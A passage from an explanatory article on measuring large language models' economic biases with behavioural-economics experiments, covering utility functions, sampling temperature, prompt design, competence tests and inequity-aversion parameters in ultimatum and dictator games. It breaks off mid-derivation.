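# Measuring the economic biases of large language models with behavioural-economics experiments

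## Utility, economic biases and language models as experimental subjects

Behavioural economics studies how people's choices depart from the predictions of standard economic theory. Much of its evidence comes from small, controlled experiments in which a subject accepts or rejects a share of ten dollars, picks between a sure sum and a gamble, or chooses between 920 dollars now and 1,000 dollars in a month. Since 2022, researchers have put the same kinds of questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They fit economists' formulas for human choice to the models' answers and compare the resulting parameters with those of human subjects.

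### Homo economicus and the utility function

Standard theory starts from an idealised agent, *homo economicus*, who is consistent and maximises its own payoff. Few economists think that people behave this way, but the agent is a useful benchmark because economists can work out what it would do and measure how far real choices differ. An economic bias is a systematic departure of choices from a stated benchmark, so random errors do not count. A bias in this sense need not be a mistake, and whether a choice shows one depends on the benchmark.

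Economists summarise an agent's choices with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The simplest version records only the order of the agent's preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam can be assigned the utilities 3, 2 and 1, or equally 300, 2 and 1. Such numbers exist for any finite list of options if the agent can rank every pair and the rankings never form a cycle. They don't show how much better Cardiff is than Bangkok, so economists use gambles to measure that.

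An experimenter offers a subject a choice between a sure amount of money and a coin flip that pays 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. She turns down 30 dollars, accepts 50, and is indifferent at 40. Forty dollars is therefore her certainty equivalent for the flip, the sure amount she values as much as the gamble. If we assign utility 0 to nothing and 1 to 100 dollars, the flip has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, so 40 dollars also has utility ½. Other gambles give other points, and the curve through them is her utility function for money. The first 40 dollars add as much utility as the next 60, so extra money matters less to her the more she already has.

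The function only summarises her choices, so it would be the same whether she felt cheerful or miserable about her 40 dollars. Its scale is also arbitrary. If the ends were set at 1 and 5 instead of 0 and 1, the utility of 40 dollars would be 3 instead of 0.5, and every choice would stay the same. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether a person gets more utility from 40 dollars than a language model does, but researchers can compare the shapes of the two curves, for instance how fast each one flattens.

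Whether her answer of 40 dollars is a bias depends on the benchmark. The flip pays 50 dollars on average, so her answer is a bias against the benchmark of maximising expected money, because she gives up ten dollars to avoid the risk. It is not a bias against the weaker benchmark of consistency, because the curve describes her perfectly well. A pair of questions from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979), which Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put to language models in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, can reveal inconsistency. In the first question, the subject has just received 1,000 dollars and chooses between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. In the second, she has received 2,000 dollars and chooses between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Most people take the certain option in the first question and gamble in the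 second. Yet in both questions the certain option leaves her with 1,500 dollars and the gamble leaves her with either 1,000 or 2,000, so no utility function over final amounts can rank the certain option higher in one and the gamble higher in the other. Economists also use revealed-preference tests to check whether a whole set of choices fits any stable utility function.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, while most philosophers take them to be judgements that explain choices. Work on language models can use the economists' definition, because a utility function fitted to a model's answers summarises those answers regardless of what happens inside the model. This approach has limits. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), Ross, Kim and Lo acknowledge that utility functions do not describe behaviour completely,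 and that their own experiments assume a model would do what it says it would do.

Human subjects depart from *homo economicus* in many ways, and three matter most for the experiments on models. First, people dislike unequal splits. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. *Homo economicus* would accept one dollar out of ten, but people rarely do. Second, people give extra weight to losses and to small probabilities. Losing 50 dollars matters more to them than winning 50, and they tend to treat a one-in-twenty chance as if it were larger. Third, people prefer early money and will give up a good part of a later sum to avoid the wait. The rational benchmark is least clear for this third habit because, as Ross and colleagues point out, a sensible discount rate depends on factors such as interest rates, and nobody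 has settled on a single rational value.

### How a language model produces a choice

A subject in a laboratory reads instructions and ticks a box. A language model receives a prompt, a piece of text that describes the game and asks for an answer, and it continues the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a part of a word. For every possible next token the model computes a raw score, the logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

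$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z* is the logit of a token, *p* is its probability and *T* is the temperature, which the researcher can often set. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Suppose a model can answer only "accept" or "reject", and the logit of "accept" is higher by 1. At temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities as the model computed them, it answers "accept" 73 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.5 it accepts 88 per cent of the time, and at temperature 2, 62 per cent. At temperature 0 the program always takes the top-scoring token, so the model accepts every time. The model is the same in all four cases, so an acceptance rate is hard to interpret without the temperature.

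Because the draw is random, a single answer is weak evidence of how a model tends to respond, so researchers repeat the same prompt many times. Ross and colleagues sampled most of their prompts 100 times at temperature 1. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, instead ended their prompts just before the decisive word and read the probabilities of the permitted answers directly, which gives the same result as infinitely many samples. If a model assigns 0.70 to "accept", 0.25 to "reject" and 0.05 to everything else, the acceptance rate is 0.70 / 0.95, or about 74 per cent. The denominator is the total probability of the permitted answers, and it also serves as a check on the prompt, because a low value means the model was likely to write something else. In their ultimatum game, this total reached 99.5 per cent for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI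 model of 2022. The method suits models that answer immediately. When a model first writes out its reasoning, the probability of the final word depends on that reasoning, and repeated sampling is the practical way to average over the variation.

Repeated runs of one language model are a different kind of data from the answers of many human subjects. If 70 out of 100 people accept an offer, the figure describes a population in which some accept and others refuse, whereas 70 acceptances in 100 runs of one model describe a single probability distribution. More runs estimate that distribution more precisely but provide no information about other models, or about the same model under another wording. The runs are also independent, unlike repeated questions to one person, because the model has no memory of earlier runs unless the researcher includes them in the prompt. Horton, Filippas and Manning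 (2023) use this independence in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They ask the same simulated respondent four versions of a question about a road-safety budget, each presenting a different option as the status quo, a manipulation that a person would probably have noticed.

The spread of a model's answers could in principle stand in for the spread among people. Horton and colleagues argue that a language model resembles a random number generator more than an average. After training on millions of reports of random numbers between 0 and 1, it would produce numbers from the whole range rather than keep answering 0.5. In practice the spread is often too small. When Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge price rises at a hardware store after a snowstorm, giving it various political outlooks, about half of the combinations of outlook and price produced the same answer in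 all 100 runs. On general-knowledge questions, most of the people simulated by text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave the exact melting point of aluminium, 660 degrees centigrade. Aher and colleagues, who ran this experiment, call the effect a hyper-accuracy distortion and suspect that training models to be more truthful is partly the cause. These models all date from 2022 and 2023, but *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews several later studies that also suggest models' choices vary less than people's.

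### Two purposes with different benchmarks

The aluminium answers are a fault in a model simulating a member of the public, but not in a science tutor, which ought to know the melting point. The same distinction applies to research on economic biases, where Bini and colleagues ask both how reliable models are as tools for studying human behaviour and how AI agents behave in tasks that people used to do themselves.

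People already ask models for financial advice and let software agents shop for them. Reusens and colleagues treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party decides on behalf of another with imperfect knowledge of what the other wants. A human-like bias is usually unwelcome in such an agent, since a user gains nothing when it turns down a good offer because of the wording. *Homo economicus* is a reasonable first benchmark, though not quite the right one, because the payoffs and preferences that count are the user's. Ross and colleagues observe that someone saving for retirement may want more caution than maximising expected money allows. Random variation also matters, because a user who asks once gets a single draw from the model's distribution of answers.

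A model that stands in for human subjects should reproduce what people did, including their inconsistencies and their disagreements with each other, so a perfectly rational model is a poor substitute. Bini and colleagues sort each answer as rational, human-like (the irrational answer that most human subjects gave) or neither. A human-like answer counts in favour of using the model as a stand-in and usually against using it as an adviser. Only answers that are neither rational nor human-like count against both uses. Headlines that call models "biased" or "more rational than people" tend to leave out this distinction, and they are hard to interpret without knowing what the model will be used for.

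### Where the experiments came from

Early work mostly used language models as stand-ins for human participants. In August 2022 Aher and colleagues proposed the Turing Experiment, which tests whether a model can reproduce the findings of a study with a whole sample of participants, rather than pass for one person as in Alan Turing's original test. They combined 500 surnames from United States census data with the titles Mr and Ms to create 1,000 characters, whom they matched into 10,000 pairs for the ultimatum game. With text-davinci-002, acceptance rates closely followed the human pattern. The simulated responders almost always accepted offers of half or more of the ten dollars and rarely accepted one dollar or nothing. The smaller models accepted at much the same rate whatever the offer.

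With text-davinci-002, characters with men's names accepted two dollars from a woman about 60 per cent of the time, while those with women's names accepted two dollars from a man about 20 per cent of the time. A name in the prompt can therefore also shift a model's choices in a regular way. The result is much weaker evidence that the model reproduces how real men and women behave, because human studies of the game disagree on how the sexes differ.

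Horton's paper followed in January 2023, and its first draft tested GPT-3. It introduced the name *homo silicus* for a language model used in the way economists use *homo economicus*. They give it an endowment, information and preferences, place it in a situation and see what it does. Horton and colleagues present this as closer to theory than to data collection, a cheap way to find ideas that still need testing on people. Their later experiments, in a revision of February 2026, support this caution. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model to choose between ways of dividing money in games from a well-known 2002 study. Without further instructions, the models chose quite differently from the human subjects. Llama tended to make selfish choices and the other three tended to choose the largest total payout, even though the 2002 study was almost certainly in the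 training data of all four. It is reassuring that the models were not simply reciting the published result, but economists could not have used them unadjusted to predict it.

These papers compared models with people one experiment at a time, for example by setting one acceptance curve beside another. In 2024, Ross and colleagues proposed using fitted utility functions as a common measure, and applied the idea to nine models from 2023 and early 2024 with text versions of classic games. A fitted parameter puts a model, a human sample and an ideal agent on one scale, and the comparison can be repeated when a new model comes out. But the parameter also hides a lot, including whether the model understood the game, because a fitting procedure will return a number for almost any set of answers. Ross and colleagues therefore required each model to pass a test of whether it could follow the rules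 and do the arithmetic before they interpreted its choices.

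## Turning an economic experiment into text prompts

Ross and colleagues split each game into two messages. The system prompt, which applies to the whole exchange, contains the rules and the required answer format. The user prompt, the message a person would normally type, contains one turn of the game, such as an offer of three dollars out of ten. They sent each combination 100 times, at temperature 1, to their nine models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 2.1, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2.

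### From the rules to a switching point

In the gambling game, the system prompt instructs the model to compare a gamble with each of several sure amounts. Accepting a sure amount means taking it instead of the gamble, and rejecting it means playing the gamble. Negative sums are losses. The model must write "accept" or "reject" beside every sure amount, then a reason, and nothing else. In one turn, the gamble has a 10 per cent chance of losing 50 dollars and a 90 per cent chance of losing 100 dollars. The user prompt also gives the expected value, −95 dollars, and lists seven sure losses: 50, 52.60, 56.41, 62.01, 70.23, 82.29 and 100 dollars.

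A sensible player accepts a sure loss of 50, the gamble's best outcome, and rejects a sure loss of 100, its worst. The certainty equivalent lies where the player switches from accepting to rejecting, which the list locates only roughly. For example, a player who minimises the expected loss would accept 82.29 and reject 100. The midpoint is about 91, four dollars away from the correct certainty equivalent of 95. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), whose experiment on 25 graduate students was the model for this game, reduced this error by showing each subject a second, finer list around the first switching point.

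The other two games have shorter prompts. In the ultimatum game, the model plays proposer and responder in separate prompts, with whole-dollar offers from a pot of up to ten dollars. In the waiting game, it chooses between two options, such as 1,000 dollars in a month or 920 dollars now, and copies out its choice. Ross and colleagues varied the delay from one month to 50 years and the immediate sum from 1,000 dollars down to zero, which gave 217 combinations. In both games, the switching point is where the share of runs with a given answer crosses 50 per cent. Ross and colleagues fitted the utility functions to these switching points and certainty equivalents rather than to individual answers.

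The order of the fields in the answer also matters, because a language model writes from left to right. The responder in the ultimatum game has to work out both players' payoffs before it accepts or rejects, so the sums can influence the decision. The proposer names its offer first and does the sums afterwards. In all three games the reason comes after the choice, so it cannot have affected the choice and may only justify it.

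### Competence tests

Each game has its own test. In the ultimatum game, a model must correctly state what both players would receive, so if it offers four dollars out of ten, it should expect to keep six. In the gambling game, each list of answers must have a single switching point, so a model that accepts a sure loss of 50 dollars, rejects 60 and accepts 70 gives an invalid answer. A model passes each of these two tests if more than 80 per cent of its answers are valid. In the waiting game, a model must value a sum less as the delay grows. It fails if it treats 1,000 dollars in 20 years as worth 50 dollars today but the same sum in 50 years as worth 100. It must also prefer some money, however late, to none.

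| Game | Passed | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 6 of 9 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 13B |
| Gambling | 2 of 9 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo |
| Waiting | 3 of 9 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro |

Some failures were blatant. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and the two larger Llama models sometimes preferred zero dollars now to a positive sum later, which no discount rate can explain. But Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also pass and still misunderstand the game. Llama 2 13B got the arithmetic of the ultimatum game right and then rejected every offer. The test cannot show whether this reflects extreme envy or a model that writes "reject" whatever the question.

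Leaving out the models that failed makes the remaining parameters more meaningful, but it narrows what they describe. All of the study's results on risk and loss come from two models by one company, in versions from June 2023 and January 2024, and Ross and colleagues themselves say that their results make it difficult to generalise about language models as a class. Two of the three tests also check consistency, which is half the definition of *homo economicus*, so the models that pass are likely to look more like *homo economicus* than the full nine would. Human subjects who gave inconsistent answers stayed in the sample, because Tversky and Kahneman's computer rejected those answers and showed the problem again.

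In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) argue that the waiting-game test is closer to a test of reliability than of competence, and they measure the two separately. For competence, they tell the model what annual interest rate the user wants it to apply, so that each question has a right answer. At 10 per cent, compounded continuously, 100 dollars now is worth 110.52 dollars in a year, so the model should refuse to wait for 110 and agree to wait for 111. For reliability, they leave the rate out and measure how closely the model's choices fit any single rate. A model could apply a stated rate perfectly and still have no stable rate of its own, so a test that only checks for consistency could miss its ability to apply the rate it is given.

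Newer models do well on both competence and reliability. Fish and colleagues tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025. On questions about delayed money, all 15 models that took the competence test scored at least 0.90 out of 1. Of the 16 they scored for reliability, only Gemini 1.5 Pro fell below 0.80. Excluding failures therefore distorts the results much less than it did in 2024, at least for questions as simple as these.

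### When the prompt gives away the benchmark

The weakest part of the gambling prompt is the line that gives the expected value. Maximising expected money, the benchmark, requires calculating that number, so a model that is given it can ignore the probabilities. By accepting every sure loss smaller than 95 dollars, the model will appear perfectly risk-neutral, with no distortion of probabilities. The competence test does not check whether the model could have calculated the 95 itself.

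Ross and colleagues had a good reason to include the line stating the expected value, since Tversky and Kahneman's screen also displayed it for every gamble. Their human subjects still mostly departed from it. GPT-4 Turbo also departed from it in part. Although the prompts gave the expected value for both gains and losses, the model distorted only the probabilities of losses. Running the same gambles with and without the line would test its effect, but the published robustness checks change the answer format and the options while leaving the line in place.

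There is indirect evidence that stating a gamble's expected value in the prompt affects a model's choices. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, gave fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (points in a game, not pieces of text) and a sure amount of between 5 and 15 tokens. The earlier models came closer to risk neutrality when all eleven sure amounts appeared in one prompt, and when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Both conditions make it easier to calculate the expected value and compare it with the sure amounts. If calculating the expected value moves a model towards risk neutrality, stating it in the prompt probably does too.

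The line may be unnecessary for the latest models. The certainty equivalent, averaged over the formats, was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A risk-neutral model would score 9.5 if the sure amounts are in whole tokens and it takes the sure ten when both options are worth ten. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate the expected value whether or not the format helps them do so. If so, their choices reflect a decision rule learned for this kind of question, and a curve fitted to those choices is weak evidence of how they would behave when they can't calculate an expected value.

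A model can also recall the answer to a well-known question, because the original study and its results are probably in its training data. Ross and colleagues reworded the original instructions for this reason but could not rule out that some answers came from memory.

### Answer format, option order and temperature

Ross and colleagues ran three robustness checks. When they changed the fields of the answer format, only GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its strategy significantly, and only as proposer in the ultimatum game. When they changed the order and labels of the options, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B shifted slightly in the waiting game. When they set the temperature to 0, no model changed its strategy significantly.

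The temperature check is less demanding than it looks, because the switching point cannot move when a model answers with a single word, "accept" or "reject". At temperature 0, the model accepts whenever the probability of "accept" is above 50 per cent, and the ultimatum and waiting games also put the switching point at 50 per cent. Temperature 0 only removes the variation around that point.

Other studies have found larger effects of format. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B play five roles in games such as the ultimatum game. In one condition the models could name any amount, and in the other they picked from 21 listed amounts. The average choice differed significantly between the conditions in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and role. The payoffs were the same in both conditions,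 so researchers who used only one format would have mistaken some of its effect for a preference.

Among the newest models, the sensitivity varies a great deal. Mikaelson and colleagues found that the order of the options made no difference to the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and neither did showing the sure amounts together or separately. For Claude Opus 5, the order moved the certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens and the presentation by 1.46, on a gamble worth ten. (Their text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but the measure is a spread, so its higher numbers mean the opposite.)

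Many researchers now swap the order of the options in half of the runs. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), which covers 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, does this for its lotteries. Swapping cancels out a preference for the first option on average, but it can also hide that preference. A model that always picks the first option would choose the gamble in exactly half of the runs at every sure amount, so it would seem indifferent between the gamble and each of those amounts. Results should therefore be reported separately for each order.

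That study also asks each model most questions only 10 times, whereas Ross and colleagues ask 100 times. If the true acceptance rate is 70 per cent, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with 10 runs and under 5 with 100. Ten runs are enough for a model that nearly always gives the same answer, but too few to locate the switching point of a model whose answers vary.

### Several questions at once, one word, or reasoning first

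Bini and colleagues put several scenarios into a single request to the model and treat each request as one participant. They make 100 requests per question at temperature 0.5. For each scenario, the model returns a choice, a confidence score between 0 and 1, a short explanation, and a label classifying its own reasoning as intuitive or analytical.

Researchers bundle questions to catch inconsistency within one participant. In the pair of questions about 1,000 and 2,000 dollars described earlier, a participant shows the bias by taking the certain option in one question and gambling in the other. Suppose a researcher asks the two questions in separate runs, and the model takes the certain option in 60 per cent of runs of the first question and gambles in 60 per cent of runs of the second. The researcher can't tell how many participants were inconsistent, because no run of the first question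 is linked to a run of the second. If each call contains both questions, the researcher can count the inconsistent participants directly.

When both questions are in one prompt, the answers are no longer independent. The model may recognise that the questions lead to the same final amounts, or repeat its first answer. Bini and colleagues tell the model to treat the scenarios as separate, but this is weaker than asking the questions separately. Bundling questions can also cause errors. Wang and colleagues gave four models 25 investment decisions, either one at a time with the earlier rounds included or all in one prompt. They scored the consistency of the choices, where 1 means that some utility function could have produced them all. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored about 1 in both formats. In the single prompt, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.95 to 0.84 and Qwen2.5 7B from 0.98 to 0.74.

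A researcher can also force a one-word answer and read off the probabilities of the permitted words, as Aher and colleagues did. This shows how strongly a model favours an answer, while a few sampled answers may show only which one it favours. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gives an example with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the options as well as a choice. Jev had to pick between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. It gave the gamble a probability 34 percentage points higher when the outcomes were worded as losses than when they were worded as gains. Its choices alone would suggest that wording had little effect, because it still took the certain option in 485 of 500 runs with the loss wording. In an edited version of the task, all 1,000 choices were for the certain option, and the loss wording lowered the probability of the gamble by 11 points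 instead of raising it.

If Jev chose at random according to these probabilities, its choices would have moved by similar amounts. They barely moved, so the probabilities show a sensitivity to wording but do not predict how often Jev gambles. The reversal is also a reason not to draw conclusions from a single version of a classic question.

A forced one-word answer cannot show what a model would choose after thinking the problem through. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models for a choice alone, a choice with a one-sentence reason, or a choice with a short mathematical explanation. Models trained to reason before they answer, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, made nearly the same choices in all three conditions, and the order of the options hardly affected them. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were sensitive to both the type of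 explanation requested and the order of the options. Asking for a one-sentence reason brought most models closer to maximising the expected payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them further away again. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training may just produce more words. They did not test whether the explanation's position before or after the choice matters, so the result is hard to interpret.

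Written reasoning helps expose misunderstandings, such as a model confusing the two players. But it is poor evidence of why the model made its choice. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that such explanations often don't reflect what produced the answer. In a study of AI advisers, it still makes sense to let the model reason first if people will use it that way.

### Imaginary money and missing answers

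Economists usually pay subjects according to their choices, so that a careless answer can lose them money. Nobody can pay a language model this way. For gambles, this difference between models and people is smaller, because Tversky and Kahneman's human parameters also come from choices about imaginary money. They paid each subject a flat 25 dollars for taking part.

Researchers can at least describe a payment in the prompt. Of the twelve published experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, four did so throughout, two did so for some tasks and six did not. In their own investment task, removing the payment rule made almost no difference to consistency. However, in the original prompt they asked for solutions that maximise the payoff, while in the version without payment they asked for those the model likes most. Because the stated goal changed along with the incentive, the comparison does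 not fully isolate the incentive's effect.

The size of the imaginary sums affects the results. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a gamble from 10 dollars to 10 million and measured how much of it a model would give up for certainty. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5 per cent at the lowest stakes and 15 per cent at the highest. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10 to 24 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol from nothing to about 8. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to zero throughout. A parameter estimated from ten-dollar questions is therefore a poor guide to how a model would handle larger sums, such as someone's pension. In another experiment, the prompt linked the tokens to a consequence, such as money for a person or extra computing power for an AI system. Eight of nine models changed their choices, nearly always becoming more cautious. It is unclear whether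 models treat any of these stakes as real, and Mikaelson and colleagues take no position on it.

Some runs produce no usable answer. A model may reply that, as an AI, it cannot make decisions, or discuss the problem at length without choosing, or offer more money than it has. Researchers usually discard such runs and sample again until they have enough valid ones. Wang and colleagues found that only four of the twelve studies reported how many runs they had discarded. If a model accepts in 60 of 100 runs, rejects in 10 and gives no valid answer in 30, its acceptance rate among valid answers is 86 per cent. The true rate could be anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent, depending on what the other 30 answers would have been.

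A researcher can also press the model to answer. Bini and colleagues did this in two tasks, which involved forecasts and investments based on charts, by adding an instruction always to give a concrete number. This replaces refusals with answers that the model would not have given to an ordinary user. Newer models also refuse. Mikaelson and colleagues report very high refusal rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and count them as a sign of extreme risk aversion. A study that discarded those runs would estimate the model's caution only from the runs in which it made a choice.

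## Unequal splits: the ultimatum and dictator games

The dictator game works like the ultimatum game, except that the responder cannot refuse the split of the money chosen by the proposer, who is now called the dictator. *Homo economicus* would offer the smallest possible sum in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game.

People are more generous than that. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, pooled 875 ultimatum offers from earlier experiments. About 71 per cent were between 40 and 50 per cent of the pool, fewer than 4 per cent were below 20 per cent, and almost none were above half. Dictators give less, but many still give something. In one experiment Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20 per cent of dictators gave nothing, another 20 per cent gave half, and the rest fell in between.

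A dictator who gives money away presumably objects to keeping it all. A generous proposer in the ultimatum game may object to this too, or may simply fear that the responder will refuse a low offer. This ambiguity causes most of the trouble when researchers estimate parameters from a language model's offers.

### The Fehr-Schmidt function

Fehr and Schmidt explain the human results with a utility function in which players care about their own payoff and also dislike any gap between the two payoffs:

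$$U_i = x_i - \alpha \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

Here $x_i$ is the player's own payoff and $x_j$ the other player's. The envy parameter α is the utility she loses for each dollar she is behind, and the guilt parameter β is the utility she loses for each dollar she is ahead. Take a player with α = 0.75 and β = 0.25 and a pool of ten dollars. If she gets seven dollars and the other player three, she is ahead by four and her utility is 7 − 0.25 × 4 = 6. An equal split gives her 5, so she prefers the seven-three split. If she gets three and the other player seven, her utility is 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0, the same as if both got nothing.

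β = 0.5 is the point at which the richer player is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, because giving it away costs her a dollar but narrows the gap by two. At β = 1, she would destroy a dollar of her own just to reduce her lead. Fehr and Schmidt find this very implausible and assume that β is below 1. They set no upper limit on α, and they think some people would pay a dollar to make a richer opponent lose 1.25 dollars, as a player with α = 4 would.

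They chose a rough distribution of human parameters to fit the ultimatum data. For envy, 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. For guilt, 30 per cent have a β of 0, 30 per cent have 0.25 and 40 per cent have 0.6. The averages are 0.85 for envy and about 0.32 for guilt, but people vary too widely for the averages to describe most of them.

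### Envy from the smallest accepted offer

Suppose a responder receives an offer *s*, less than half of a pool *P*. If she accepts, the proposer keeps *P* − *s* and is ahead of her by *P* − 2*s*, so her utility is *s* − α(*P* − 2*s*). If she rejects, it is zero. At the smallest offer she is willing to accept, the two are equal, which gives

$$\alpha = \frac{s}{P - 2s}$$

A responder who accepts three dollars out of ten, but nothing less, has an α of 3 / (10 − 6) = 0.75. α rises steeply as this threshold approaches half of the total. A threshold of four dollars gives an α of 2, and a threshold of 4.50 gives 4.5. Small errors in measuring a high threshold therefore cause large errors in α.

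Envy cannot make a player refuse an equal split, because neither player gets more than the other. Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, rejected every offer it received from Ross and colleagues. They describe its envy parameter, α, as extremely large and leave it out of their chart. But no value of α produces this behaviour, so the function does not describe the model.

A more widespread problem comes from whole-dollar offers. A responder who doesn't care about inequality accepts every positive offer, so her true α is 0. But if the smallest positive offer is one dollar, the formula takes *s* = 1 and gives 1 / (*P* − 2), which is 0.5 for a pool of four dollars and 0.125 for a pool of ten. The formula divides by zero for a pool of two dollars, because one dollar is already an equal split. From her answers, we can conclude only that α lies between zero and the calculated value. Ross and colleagues used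 pools of two to ten dollars, for which this range can be wide.

Two simple changes shrink this error. One is to place the threshold halfway between the highest rejected offer and the lowest accepted one. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) did this with human subjects and a pool of 20 pounds in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, whose method Ross and colleagues adapted. A subject who rejected an offer of zero but accepted one pound got an α of about 0.03. The other change is to use a larger *P*. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a prompt with a pool of 100 dollars that asks directly for the smallest acceptable offer. An answer of one dollar gives an α of about 0.01.

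Ross and colleagues' main finding about envy holds despite this problem. Apart from Llama 2 13B, the models that passed their competence test had lower envy parameters (α) than people. Rounding up to whole dollars can only overstate α, so these models' true difference from people is probably larger than the chart shows.

The same error is easier to see in a replication. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, gave the game to Gemma-7B, a small open model that Google released in 2024, again with pools of two to ten dollars and 100 runs of each prompt. They report that it accepted any positive offer and estimate its α at about 0.454. A responder with no envy would score 0.34 on average over the pools from three to ten dollars, so most of this estimate probably comes from rounding. Corazzini and colleagues are right that Gemma is less inclined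 than people to punish a low offer, but their estimate is not evidence that it has any such inclination.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked for the lowest acceptable share as a number between 0 and 1 instead of an amount in whole dollars. They tested six models released between December 2023 and August 2025, with pools of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. The table gives each model's average lowest acceptable share and the α that follows from it.

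| Model | Lowest acceptable share | Envy (α) from that share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 7.1 |

Four of the six α values are well below the human average of 0.85, and GPT-5 mini is almost exactly *homo economicus*. The two high values belong to the two smallest models and are poor measurements. Mistral's answers varied a lot around an equal split, where small changes in the answer change α the most. Llama 3.2 usually accepted only offers of at least half, but it accepted almost anything when it played for itself against another AI. Its average of 36 per cent mixes these two patterns, so the resulting α of 1.3 doesn't describe its behaviour in either case.

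### Why an ultimatum offer does not measure guilt

Measuring the guilt parameter requires a different experiment, and Blanco and colleagues designed a modified dictator game for this. Each subject makes 21 choices between keeping all 20 pounds, which leaves the other player with nothing, and an equal payoff for both players. The equal payoff rises down the list from nothing each to 20 pounds each. Most subjects switch at some point from keeping the 20 pounds to taking the equal payoff.

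If the subject keeps the whole pool *P*, she is ahead by *P*, so her utility is *P* − β*P*. An equal payoff of *x* each has no gap and is worth *x*. At the point where she likes the two options equally,

$$\beta = 1 - \frac{x}{P}$$

A lower *x* means stronger guilt. Someone who is indifferent at 12 pounds each would give up 8 pounds to avoid the inequality, so her β is 0.4, while someone who is indifferent at 6 pounds each would give up 14, so her β is 0.7.

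Ross and colleagues use the same formula but have no modified dictator game. They replace *x* with the model's average offer in the ultimatum game. This reverses the measure, because a higher *x* means less generosity, whereas a higher offer means more. A proposer who offered nothing would get a β of 1, and one who offered everything would get 0. Yet their text describes the parameter as a tendency to offer more than necessary. The next table applies their formula to the average offers they report for the six models, all from 2023 and early 2024.

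| Model | Average offer | Guilt (β) by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51% | 0.49 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 0.54 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave away the most but has the lowest guilt score (β). The comparison with people is also flawed. Ross and colleagues conclude that language models score higher on guilt than humans, but this is only because the human values, taken from Fehr and Schmidt, were calculated differently. Human proposers offer about 40 per cent on average, and the formula used for the models would give them a β of 0.60, higher than that of any of the six models.

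Correcting the sign would not rescue the measure. If the responder accepts an offer *s* of up to half the pool, the proposer's utility is

$$(P - s) - \beta(P - 2s) = (1 - \beta)P + (2\beta - 1)s$$

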